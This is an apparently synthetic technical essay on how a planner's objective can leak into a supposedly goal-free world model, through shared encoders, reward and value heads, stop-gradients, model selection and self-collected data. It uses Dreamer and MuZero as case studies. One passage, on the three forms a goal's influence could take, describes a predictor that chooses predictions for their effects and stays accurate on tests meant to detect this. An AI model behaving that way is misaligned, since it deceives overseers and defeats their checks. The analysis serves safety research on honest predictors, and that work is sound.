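# Indirect coupling between world models and planners: shared representations, stop-gradients and model selection

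## How a planner can shape a model that is trained only to predict

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through reward, often pairs a world model with a planner, which uses the model to choose actions. The planner can be a search procedure that compares imagined futures, or a policy (a rule from situations to actions) that learns from the model's predictions. The world model is trained to predict correctly, while the planner aims for a high return, which is the sum of rewards an agent collects, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

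Two definitions of a world model keep it separate from the planner. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The paper's description of the environment contains no reward. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, likewise places the reward, the discount and the policy outside the model, among the components that use its outputs. In practice, however, the planner and the model often share part of one neural network, and developers may keep whichever version of the model leads to the best decisions. The planner's objective can then influence a model whose own training loss includes no goal.

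*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rests part of the safety case for its Scientist AI design on training that never rewards the predictor for the downstream effects of its answers. If a goal can enter by another route, a loss function that scores only prediction cannot guarantee this on its own, so people who want a predictor without goals have to check more than the loss function.

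### A small agent and its training signal

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, an agent small enough to serve as the example. DreamerV2 learns one Atari video game at a time on a single graphics processor. Its world model has about 20 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

At each step the agent receives an image of the screen. A network called the encoder compresses this image and a running memory of earlier steps into a latent state, which the rest of the agent works from. Separate small networks called heads use the latent state to predict the image, the reward, and whether the game continues. A transition predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action, without access to the next image.

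The planner consists of two further networks of about a million parameters each. The actor picks actions, and the critic estimates the return from a given latent state. Both learn from imagined trajectories, in which the transition predictor runs forward for 15 steps and the reward head predicts the reward at each step. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with a higher estimated return. The actor then plays the real game, which adds new experience to the dataset.

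Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the recorded facts. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and it does so by working backward from the loss through the network. A head that reads the latent state therefore also sends a training signal into the encoder, unless the developer blocks it. The usual block is a stop-gradient, an instruction that lets a value pass forward through a network but keeps the training signal from passing back. In DreamerV2 the paths look like this:

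```
FORWARD (values)
image --> encoder --> latent state --> image head     --> predicted image
                                   --> reward head    --> predicted reward
                                   --> transition     --> next latent state
                                   --> actor, critic  --> action, estimated return

BACKWARD (training signal)
encoder <-- latent state <-- image head     <-- error in the image
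encoder <-- latent state <-- reward head    <-- error in the reward
encoder <-- latent state <-- transition     <-- error in the next latent state
encoder     latent state  X  actor, critic  <-- planner's losses (cut here)
```

Hafner and colleagues cut the gradient on the last line by holding the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn. For the encoder, this has the same effect as a stop-gradient at that point. Without the cut, the planner's losses would also reshape the latent state, and the formula for the prediction loss would not show this.

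From here on, a goal-free model is one whose training loss has no term that depends on reward, value (the return expected from a state) or the planner's choices. The published DreamerV2 is not goal-free, because the reward head's error also trains the encoder. With a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward head, everything upstream of that head would be goal-free. The head would still learn to predict reward from the latent state, but its error would no longer affect how that state is computed. The definition deliberately covers only the loss, not how the developer chose the model from among others, so a goal-free model can still reflect a goal through that choice.

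### The opposite design: value equivalence

Some researchers let the goal in on purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on whatever its planning needs. Their definition uses the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$, the basic step in calculating values. Given a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, the operator returns, for each state, the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average of $v$ over the states that may come next. A model with operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, when

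$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Suppose a button leads with equal chance to a red room or a blue room and gives no immediate reward, and $v$ values both rooms at 5. With a discount of 0.9, the correct result for pressing the button is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A model that always predicts the red room also gives 4.5, so it is value equivalent even though it gets the colour wrong half the time. If $\mathcal{V}$ also includes a function that values red at 5 and blue at 1, the model is no longer value equivalent, because the correct result for that function is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the model still gives 4.5.

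Every added policy or function can only shrink the set of acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues show that in a world with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions of freedom in the transition probabilities. With ten states and four actions, an unconstrained model has 360 such dimensions. Four policies and three functions lower the bound to 280, and four policies and ten functions lower it to zero, leaving only the true model. A planner that considers few policies can therefore use a model that is wrong in many respects.

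Maximum likelihood, the standard goal-free method, fits a model to observed transitions without regard to how the model will be used. In the same work, Grimm and colleagues prove that when none of the available models matches the true environment, maximum likelihood may miss one that would have worked perfectly for planning. Developers therefore have a practical reason to let planning influence training, which is one reason to study the indirect routes.

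MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) builds it from a representation function (an encoder), a dynamics function that takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a reward, and a prediction function that outputs a value and a policy. Training unrolls the model for five imagined steps and compares its output with three targets: the observed reward, the return that followed, and the move probabilities from the planner's own tree search. The only other term in the loss is a standard penalty on large parameters. Nothing requires the latent state to match the game's true state or to hold enough information to redraw the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the dynamics function has no target of its own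 either, since only rewards, values and policies enter the loss. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules that AlphaZero had.

MuZero is tied fairly closely to the theory of value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a sequel to the work of Grimm and colleagues, studies models that give the right long-run value for every policy in a set. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues credit the same line of research with a proof that a simplified version of MuZero's loss bounds a model's error in these values from above. MuZero is a useful extreme for comparison because its planner shapes the model explicitly, through the loss, so the model is clearly not goal-free.

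### Four indirect routes

The harder cases lie between MuZero and a model that no planner has influenced. The planner's objective can shape a model in four ways even when the model's main loss trains only prediction.

The most visible way a planner can shape a predictive model is through a shared encoder. If a reward head, a critic or an actor uses the same latent state as the prediction heads, its training signal can change what information the encoder keeps. The transition predictor then uses a representation that partly serves the planner.

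Auxiliary losses are terms that a developer adds to the main prediction loss to shape the latent state. Some are unrelated to the goal, such as a penalty that keeps latent states spread out. Others train the model to predict reward or value, which brings the goal into training even when the developer describes these losses as aids to representation.

Stop-gradient placement determines which of these signals reach the model. Two agents with the same diagram and list of losses can differ in whether the critic's error stops at the latent state or continues into the encoder. Readers of a paper can easily miss this difference because it may appear only in the code.

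A planner can shape a model through model selection, which needs no gradient. A developer trains several models, or saves checkpoints (copies of a model's parameters at particular points in training), tries them with the planner, and keeps the one that leads to the best-scoring decisions. The developer may choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training such as the size of the network, in the same way. Training each model is an inner loop, and comparing the trained models is an outer loop around it. The outer loop depends on a goal even when the inner loop is entirely goal-free. Developers have an ordinary engineering reason to select models this way, because a model with a lower prediction error does not always produce better plans. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) investigates this problem on four simulated control tasks.

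### Why the data must stay fixed

There is one more way for a goal to leave its mark, and it can imitate all four routes. A maximum-likelihood loss for the transition probabilities has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(S,A)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid S,A)\,\|\,\tilde{p}(\cdot\mid S,A)\big)\big],$$

where $p$ stands for the true probabilities, $\tilde{p}$ for the model's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Reward appears nowhere inside the brackets. But the average runs over $\mathcal{D}$, the mix of situations and actions in the data, and if an agent gathers its own data, then its goal determines that mix. An agent that earns points at one end of a maze spends its time there, and a perfectly goal-free model will learn that end best. Chu and colleagues count this as a benefit, since experience gathered by an agent improves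 the model's accuracy in the regions that matter for decisions.

In MuZero, He and colleagues measured a similar effect. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards from the real environment. The model's error grew as the policy being evaluated moved away from the one that had collected the data. MuZero's search partly hides this weakness because it favours actions to which the policy network assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. This is plausible, but MuZero's loss also includes reward and value, so their experiment cannot show how much of the unevenness a goal-free loss would have produced on the same data.

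A fair test of the four routes therefore trains the competing models on the same recorded transitions. Grimm and colleagues did this with data from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. They fitted one transition model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence, let an agent plan with each, and scored the resulting policies in the real environment. In a four-room maze and a ball-catching game, the value-equivalent models did better throughout, and their lead was largest when the models had the least capacity. Because both kinds of model learned from the same data, the difference must come from the loss. Comparing checkpoints requires similar care at the testing stage. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) fixes a pool of 128 candidate plans for each starting state and runs them all in the simulator, so that every checkpoint chooses among the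 same plans with the same known outcomes.

### Three things a goal could do to the predictions

Suppose that a test of this kind does find an influence. It could take any of three forms, and they are not equally worrying.

The mildest effect is uneven accuracy. The model predicts better where the planner's objective needs it and worse elsewhere, but its errors have no systematic slant. Similarly, a courier who knows every one-way street on the daily round may be wrong about an unfamiliar district, but not in a way that favors anyone. Uneven accuracy can still do harm if the neglected region contains a hazard that no reward or penalty marked. Broader data or more capacity should reduce the problem, and testing the model on situations outside its usual range will reveal it.

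A biased prediction errs in the direction that raises the planner's score. Similarly, a household may set its kitchen clock ten minutes fast so that everyone leaves on time, but a guest who relies on it for another purpose gets the wrong time. DreamerV2's actor shows how a learned model could acquire such a bias. The actor's loss falls as the predicted return rises, so if that loss could also train the world model, predicting higher rewards would lower it just as well as finding better actions. The critic's loss is less dangerous because it measures an error. Bias is more serious than unevenness because the errors all point the same way. Averaging over many predictions does not remove them, and a safety check that uses the same model has the same errors. Once someone finds a steady bias, however, they can correct for it, as the guest can by subtracting ten minutes.

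A prediction chosen for its effects is one that a model gives because of what it will bring about, not because it is accurate. For example, a parent might tell a nervous child on the morning of an exam, "You will pass," to calm the child. A fixed correction does little to help, because if the child began to discount such assurances, the parent would find a more convincing way to put them. A predictor that worked like this would be pursuing an outcome in the world, and it could still answer accurately whenever accuracy served that outcome, including on tests meant to detect this behavior.

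Bengio and colleagues mainly distinguish between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to influence what happens. A predictor may be honest even when it forecasts the effects of its own published answers, provided those effects played no part in selecting the answers. Their safety argument covers harms that require many coordinated departures from the honest estimate, not harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. By that standard, a courier's ignorance of the next district is an ordinary engineering problem. The fast clock is harder to classify because its errors are consistent with one another but do not depend on the listener.

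The three forms also require different evidence. An experimenter can detect unevenness by comparing the size of the errors across regions, and bias by looking at their direction. To show that a model chooses predictions for their effects, an experimenter would have to hold the facts of a case constant, change only what the prediction would cause, and check whether the prediction changes.

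## Dreamer: a reward predictor inside the world-model loss

Dreamer is a family of four agents, published between 2019 and 2025, that learn a world model from recorded experience and train a policy on trajectories the model generates. Most of the model's training signal comes from predicting images. The goal affects the model mainly through one small loss term, the reward head's prediction error, so Dreamer is a good case for studying what information a shared encoder passes on.

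The first version of Dreamer already had a reward-prediction term in its world-model loss. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained the encoder, transition model, image head and reward head together. Their objective combines the accuracy of the predicted images, the accuracy of the predicted rewards, and a penalty for latent states that the transition model fails to predict. They justified the image term as a way to improve control. They reasoned that predicting rewards alone should produce a good enough latent state if the dataset is large and varied, but datasets are finite and rewards are often rare, so the encoder benefits from also predicting images. They also described an alternative that replaces image prediction with a contrastive task, in which the model must match each image to its own latent state among many. That version keeps the reward term, which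 does not depend on reconstructing pixels, a step that later variants such as *MuDreamer* (2024) drop.

### The DreamerV2 loss, term by term

At each time step $t$, the DreamerV2 dataset holds an image $x_t$, a reward $r_t$ and a discount factor $\gamma_t$, which is 0.999 during an episode and zero at its end. The latent state has two parts. The first, $h_t$, is a running memory of earlier steps and actions. The second, $z_t$, is a random sample from a distribution that the encoder computes after receiving the image. Hafner and colleagues minimise

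$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(\ell^{\text{image}}_t+\ell^{\text{reward}}_t+\ell^{\text{discount}}_t+\beta\,\ell^{\text{KL}}_t\big)\Big],$$

where the four terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell^{\text{image}}_t&=-\ln p_\phi(x_t\mid h_t,z_t),\\
\ell^{\text{reward}}_t&=-\ln p_\phi(r_t\mid h_t,z_t),\\
\ell^{\text{discount}}_t&=-\ln p_\phi(\gamma_t\mid h_t,z_t),\\
\ell^{\text{KL}}_t&=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p_\phi(z_t\mid h_t)\big).
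\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for every parameter of the world model, including those of the encoder.

The image term is half the squared error summed over the screen's 64 × 64 pixels, plus a constant. The reward term is half the squared error of a single number. The discount term scores a prediction of whether the episode continues.

The KL term compares the encoder's distribution over $z_t$, $q_\phi$, which uses the current image, with the transition predictor's distribution, $p_\phi$, which does not. Lowering this term trains the transition predictor to predict the encoder's output. It also pulls the encoder towards outputs that are easy to predict, which is harmful early in training, when the transition predictor is still poor. Hafner and colleagues therefore compute the term twice. One copy, weighted 0.8, has a stop-gradient on the encoder's distribution, and the other, weighted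 0.2, has one on the transition predictor's. The factor $\beta$, which scales the whole term, is 0.1 for Atari and 1 for continuous control tasks such as walking.

All four loss terms send gradients into the encoder. The KL term depends directly on the encoder's distribution, and the three heads take $h_t$ and $z_t$ as inputs, so their gradients pass back through the latent state. Because the random draw of $z_t$ has no derivative, DreamerV2 uses a straight-through gradient, which treats the sample during backpropagation as if it were the probabilities it was drawn from.

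The actor and critic losses do not update the encoder, though in continuous control the actor's gradient does pass through the world model. Training computes how a slightly different action would change the imagined states and therefore the return, which requires the derivatives of the transition predictor. It then uses this gradient to update only the actor's parameters.

Hafner and colleagues call the world model "separately trained" on these grounds. The phrase is accurate about the policy, because no choice or score of the actor appears in $\mathcal{L}(\phi)$, but it is misleading about the goal, because $r_t$ does appear there and its term trains the same latent state that the transition predictor has to forecast. The choice of which heads train the latent state can be easy to overlook in practice. A copy of DreamerV2-based code on Hugging Face keeps the image, reward and discount heads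 in one list and selects some of them by name in a separate setting, `grad_heads`. Judging by that name, this one line in a settings file controls which heads may train the latent state.

### A latent state with room for one number

A small example shows how the reward term can affect the encoder. Each observation consists of two independent numbers with mean zero, $x_1$ with variance 4 and $x_2$ with variance 1. The latent state is a single number, which the encoder computes as a weighted sum of the two. From it, linear heads predict $x_1$, $x_2$ and the reward $r = x_2$. The loss is the squared error in $x_1$ and $x_2$ plus $\lambda$ times the squared error in the reward.

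If the latent keeps $x_1$, the model reproduces $x_1$ perfectly and can do no better than predict zero for $x_2$. The average squared error is then 1 for $x_2$, which is its variance, and 1 for the reward. If the latent keeps $x_2$, the model gets $x_2$ and the reward right and loses $x_1$ altogether, at a cost of 4:

$$L(\text{keep }x_1)=1+\lambda,\qquad L(\text{keep }x_2)=4.$$

The two losses are equal at $\lambda = 3$. Below that weight, the best latent keeps $x_1$, the more variable quantity. Above it, the best latent keeps $x_2$, which the reward depends on. Mixing the two does not help, because if a share $p$ of the latent's variance comes from $x_1$, the lowest possible loss is $p(1+\lambda) + (1-p)\cdot 4$, which always lies between the losses for keeping only $x_1$ or only $x_2$.

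At $\lambda = 5$, the model predicts zero for $x_1$ in every situation. Its errors on $x_1$ are large, but they fall above and below the truth equally often, so the model's accuracy is uneven but its predictions are not biased. The two variables compete only because the latent state has room for one number. A latent state with room for two would keep both variables at any positive $\lambda$.

The threshold also depends on the units of the reward. If the reward were $r = 10x_2$, its variance would be 100 and the latent would switch at $\lambda = 0.03$. Under a squared error like DreamerV2's, multiplying all rewards by ten changes what the encoder learns to keep, even though the best behaviour is the same.

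DreamerV2's loss adds up 4,096 pixel errors and one reward error, so a feature that covers much of the screen will enter the latent state whether or not it matters for the score. A tiny object plays the role of $x_2$. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV2 did comparatively badly at Video Pinball, and they suspect that the image loss does little to make the encoder track the ball, which occupies a single pixel. The reward term should push the encoder to track it, but in this game that was apparently not enough.

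### What changed when the gradients stopped

Hafner and colleagues measured how much DreamerV2 depends on each signal by removing one at a time. They placed a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward head in one version, though the planner still received reward predictions, and between the latent state and the image head in another. They trained each version on 55 Atari games and counted a difference of less than 5% as a tie.

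| Version | Games better / tied / worse | Gamer median | Gamer mean | Clipped record mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | – | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| No reward gradients | 15 / 18 / 22 | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| No image gradients | 3 / 1 / 51 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| No layer normalisation | – | 1.66 | 5.95 | 0.25 |

A gamer score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a professional player. The last column uses human world records instead and caps each game at 1, so no single game can dominate.

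The agent barely learned to play without image gradients, but removing reward gradients hardly changed performance on the typical game. Performance fell in 22 games and rose in 15, which is weak evidence of any effect, since 37 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in three.

The gamer mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but the mean is a poor guide here because a few games can dominate it. In some, including James Bond and Crazy Climber, the professional scored so low that an agent can reach a huge multiple of the human score. A drop of about 283 times the professional's score in one such game would account for the whole difference. Removing layer normalisation, which has nothing to do with goals, lowered the mean even further but left the median and the capped mean unchanged.

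Hafner and colleagues concluded that DreamerV2 learns its general representation from images, and suggested that a latent state not fitted to past rewards may generalise better. The first claim is well supported for these games. The experiment is less informative about the model's predictions, because it measured scores and did not compare the two models' accuracy across different parts of a game. Each agent also collected its own experience, so differences in the data would confound any difference in the encoder. The result dates from 2020 and covers one small agent on one set of games. The later versions changed the losses and repeated part of the test.

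### The sign-reversal test

The ablation measures how much the reward head's signal matters, but it doesn't show whether that signal could bias the model's predictions towards good outcomes. We can answer this by calculating whether the training signal that reaches the encoder changes when we replace every reward $r$ in a fixed dataset with $-r$.

Let $u$ be the last hidden layer of the reward head, computed from the latent state $z$. The head's output and loss are

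$$\hat r = w^\top u + b,\qquad \ell=\tfrac12(\hat r-r)^2 .$$

Write $e=\hat r-r$ for the error and $J=\partial u/\partial z$ for the way the hidden layer responds to the latent state. By the chain rule, the gradient that passes back into the latent state is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=e\,J^\top w .$$

Now negate the rewards, and negate the output weights $w$ and the offset $b$ as well. The prediction becomes $-\hat r$, the error becomes $-e$, and the gradient becomes

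$$(-e)\,J^\top(-w)=e\,J^\top w .$$

The two minus signs cancel, so the encoder receives the same gradient. For example, if $z=0.2$, $u=z$, $w=2$, $b=0$ and the true reward is 1, the head predicts 0.4, the error is −0.6, and the gradient is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. In the reversed case, the reward is −1 and the weight is −2, so the prediction is −0.4, the error is 0.6, and the gradient is again 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. Training raises $z$ by the same amount in both cases.

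When the rewards are negated, training negates the weights without any extra step. The gradient for $w$ is $e\,u$, and in the reversed run it is $-e\,u$. If the weights of the two runs start as negatives of each other, they remain so after every update, and the encoders go through the same sequence of values. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) set the output weights of DreamerV3's reward head to zero at the start, because random weights had produced large imaginary rewards that delayed learning. Negating zero leaves it unchanged, so two DreamerV3 models, one trained on the rewards and the other on their negatives, meet this starting condition. If only the world-model loss trained them, with the same data, order of examples and random draws, they would end up with identical encoders and transition predictors. With random starting weights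 drawn symmetrically around zero, the match holds on average over many runs.

DreamerV3's reward head is more elaborate than the one in the calculation. It assigns probabilities to a row of possible reward values, called bins, and its loss compares these probabilities with the observed reward. The bins are symmetric around zero, so negating the reward moves the target to the mirror-image bin, and swapping the weights of opposite bins replaces the minus sign in the calculation. The size of the head's gradient does not grow with the size of the reward, which removes most of the dependence on units.

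Other losses fail the test. If the loss weighted underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates, the gradient in the example would be −3.6 with the original rewards and −1.2 with the reversed ones. If the actor's loss could reach the encoder, so that training raised the predicted reward, the gradient would be −2 in one case and +2 in the other, and that kind of signal could bias the model's predictions.

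The gradient from an ordinary reward predictor therefore carries information about which features matter, but not about which direction is better. In the two-variable example, $r=-x_2$ gives the same threshold of 3 as $r=x_2$. The reward head learns the direction, as does any planner that uses it, but both are downstream of the latent state. Passing the test also does not rule out uneven accuracy, and the result holds only for fixed data.

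### DreamerV3: the critic's error as well

DreamerV3 keeps the structure of the earlier loss and changes its balance:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big].$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ contains the image, reward and continuation terms. The other two losses both use the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the transition predictor's, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the transition predictor and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder. Neither loss provides a gradient while this divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so during that time only the prediction loss trains the encoder.

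DreamerV2 trained its critic only on imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 also trains it on real sequences from the replay buffer, the store of past experience, using a second critic loss with a weight of 0.3. The target for each recorded state combines the rewards that followed it with the returns that the current actor earns in imagination from states along that sequence.

In DreamerV3, the encoder very probably learns from the critic as well as from the reward head. Unlike imagined trajectories, replayed sequences begin with real images that pass through the encoder, so the error of a critic trained on them can reach the encoder if no stop-gradient intervenes. The formula for the world-model loss does not show this, but an ablation in the same paper stops the "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the representations, which implies that the full agent has a value gradient. PyTorch's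 *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the guide to a public reimplementation, notes that the code maintained by DreamerV3's developers also fits the critic to replayed sequences, and that in PyTorch's version this loss also trains the latent state, because the critic's inputs stay attached to the network that produced them.

This coupling is tighter than the one in DreamerV2 because a value depends on what the planner does. A change in the policy can therefore change what the world model represents. Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a corridor. The left exit always gives a reward of 1, and the right exit gives 10 when a lamp at the fork is red and 0 when it is blue. The reward at the fork is zero, so the reward head does little to train the encoder to represent the lamp's colour there. While the actor always turns left, the critic doesn't train the encoder to represent the colour either, since the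 value of the fork is 1 in both cases (ignoring the discount). Once the actor has learned to turn right on red, the value is 10 with a red lamp and 1 with a blue one, and the critic's error starts to train the encoder to tell the colours apart.

The result of the sign-reversal test now depends on whether the actor adapts. With the actor held fixed, negating every reward negates every value, and the encoder's gradient stays the same, as it did for the reward head. Over a whole training run, the actor would adapt to the reversed rewards, and the best policy would turn left on red, for −1, and right on blue, for 0. The lamp's colour would then change the value by 1 instead of 9, so the critic's signal to keep the colour would be much weaker. The direction of the goal therefore affects the encoder here, but only by changing how strongly it keeps each distinction.

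In their ablation, Hafner and colleagues used 14 tasks from different domains to compare the full agent with one version that stops the reward and value gradients and another that stops the reconstruction gradients. They report that performance depends mostly on reconstruction, which agrees with the 2020 Atari result and extends it beyond Atari. Because they stopped the reward and value gradients together, the experiment does not isolate the contribution of the critic's gradients. These agents also collected their own data.

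*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) starts from this loss and keeps training the world model during each test episode, so that the model can memorise the layout of a new maze. During testing, the method freezes the encoder and the image head and drops the image term, while the reward, continuation and KL terms keep updating the memory network and the transition predictor. The goal-dependent part of the loss is therefore a larger fraction of the total than in ordinary training. In the largest two-dimensional maze, a DreamerV3 agent's score rose from 46 to 185, and its predictions became more accurate by every measure used. For instance, the gap between predicted and actual latent states fell from 115 to 66. The comparison does not separate the effect of the reward term from that of the transition term.

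### Dreamer 4: prediction first, the task afterwards

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) changed the order of training. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learns to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never acts in the game while it learns. Its policy therefore cannot influence its training data, which removes the confound in the earlier ablations.

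In the first of three training phases, a 400-million-parameter network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them with some patches hidden. Its parameters then stay frozen while a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Neither loss includes a reward, so the whole world model is goal-free at the end of this phase.

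In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues introduce tasks by adding inputs to the transformer, called agent tokens, that carry a label for the current task, such as obtaining a particular item. One head uses the outputs at these positions to predict the human player's actions, and another uses them to predict rewards, both for the current step and the next eight. Training also continues to use the video loss. The new losses train the transformer as well as the heads, so only the tokenizer remains goal-free.

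In the third phase, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined futures. Training updates only the policy head and a new value head (the critic), while the transformer stays frozen. The critic's error therefore cannot update the world model, whereas in DreamerV3 it very probably reaches the encoder.

A mask on the transformer's attention, which lets parts of the input draw on one another, keeps the task label from affecting the predictions. The agent tokens can draw on the frames and actions, but not the reverse. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial because otherwise the model could learn to predict certain events from the task label, when only actions should cause them. Without the mask, a model given the label for finding a diamond might predict diamonds more often, since they are common in recordings with that label.

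The mask controls only which values pass forward. Because the agent tokens draw on the frame features, gradients from the policy and reward heads flow back into those features and the shared weights, and Hafner and colleagues mention no stop-gradient there. The current task cannot change a prediction directly, but the set of tasks used in the second phase can change the weights that make all predictions. The reward head's influence passes the sign-reversal test. The policy head's influence is partly directional, because Hafner and colleagues train it to imitate players only on sequences in which the player accomplishes one of the tasks.

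In the second and third phases, half of the training sequences are drawn at random from the recordings, and half come from the successful sequences. Hafner and colleagues apply the video loss only to the random half, in their words "to avoid optimistic generations". Applying it to both halves could have biased the model. Suppose that one in ten recorded attempts to leap a ravine succeeds. The share of successes in the mixed data would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so a model trained on the mixture would predict that a leap succeeds more than half the time. The error would favour the outcomes the planner is optimising for, even though the video loss is purely predictive and contains no reward term.

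In 1,000 test games, the finished agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recorded data alone. The world model's features were also a better starting point for imitating the players than those of Gemma 3, a general vision-language model trained with far more computation. This fits the finding from DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 that most of what a planner needs comes from predicting observations, although the features in this comparison had also gone through the second phase.

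Dreamer 4 freezes the transformer in the third phase partly to save computation. Hafner and colleagues note that training it along with the policy brings small additional benefits, but that the video, reward and imitation losses must then continue so that the network keeps those abilities. An unblocked policy loss would also send the world model a signal that depends on which outcomes are good, which the reward head does not do. The policy loss sorts imagined states by whether the outcome was better or worse than the critic expected, then makes the actions in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. Negating the rewards swaps the two groups. Because Hafner and colleagues weight the groups equally, the swap exactly reverses the main part of the gradient and leaves unchanged only the term that keeps the policy close to human play.

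## Dreamer variants that replace or filter pixel reconstruction

Dreamer's encoder learns mostly from image prediction, which weights all pixels equally. In the earlier example of a latent state with room for one number, let $x_1$, the more variable quantity, be the traffic in a video playing behind a robot, and let $x_2$ be the position of the robot's leg. With no reward term, the encoder keeps the traffic. If the developer blacks out the background in the target image, losing the traffic doesn't increase the prediction error, so the encoder keeps the leg. It would also keep the leg if the model had to predict something that depends only on the leg, such as the value of the state or the motor command that has just moved it. Researchers have tried all of these changes on Dreamer, and they differ in how much information about the goal they give the model.

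### MuDreamer: value and past actions in place of pixels

*MuDreamer* describes an agent that keeps most of DreamerV3's architecture but no longer trains the encoder on images. The encoder turns each image $o_t$ into features $x_t$, and the model combines these with its memory $h_t$ to draw $z_t$ as before. With $s_t$ for the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, the prediction loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=&-\ln p(r_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(R^\lambda_t\mid s_t)\\&-\ln p(a_{t-1}\mid x_t,s_{t-1})-\ln p(o_t\mid \mathrm{sg}(s_t)).\end{aligned}$$

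The first three terms train the latent state to predict the reward $r_t$, whether the episode continues ($c_t$), and the value $R^\lambda_t$. The fourth trains a head to predict which action the agent took between two images. The last trains an image decoder, but the stop-gradient (sg) keeps the decoder's error from affecting the rest of the network, so researchers use the decoder only to see what the latent state contains.

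The value target combines recorded rewards with the model's own later estimates:

$$R^\lambda_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma c_{t+1}\big[(1-\lambda)\,v'(s_{t+1})+\lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big],$$

where $v'$ is a slowly updated copy of the value head, $\gamma$ is 0.997 and $\lambda$ is 0.95. Everything in this formula comes from replayed sequences, so the target reflects the policies that collected the data, some of them long out of date. Burchi and Timofte list this as a limitation, though they found no effect on performance. A separate critic learns the current actor's value in imagination. On fixed data, then, the current actor has no influence on the world-model loss, and the value head passes the sign-reversal test for the same reason as the reward head.

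The action head predicts the action from $x_t$ and the previous latent state $s_{t-1}$. It cannot use $s_t$, because the model computes $s_t$ partly from the action, so $s_t$ already contains information about the answer. The head's training signal depends on how the agent behaves. If the policy always chose the same action in the same situation, the head could predict the action from $s_{t-1}$ alone, and the encoder would learn little from that signal.

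Removing the image target also makes collapse possible, where the encoder gives the same output for every image and the transition predictor's task becomes trivial. To prevent this, MuDreamer uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature according to its spread across a batch of examples. Without batch normalisation, the encoder's features became constant on some tasks.

MuDreamer and DreamerV3 perform about equally well on clean images. Burchi and Timofte tested MuDreamer on 20 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with scores up to 1,000 and three runs per task. It averaged 784.7, against DreamerV3's published 739.6. It scored higher on ten tasks and lower on nine, and two tasks with a four-legged robot account for most of its lead in the average. On 26 Atari games with little training data, MuDreamer had a higher mean score relative to humans (126% against 112%)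 but a lower median (43% against 49%).

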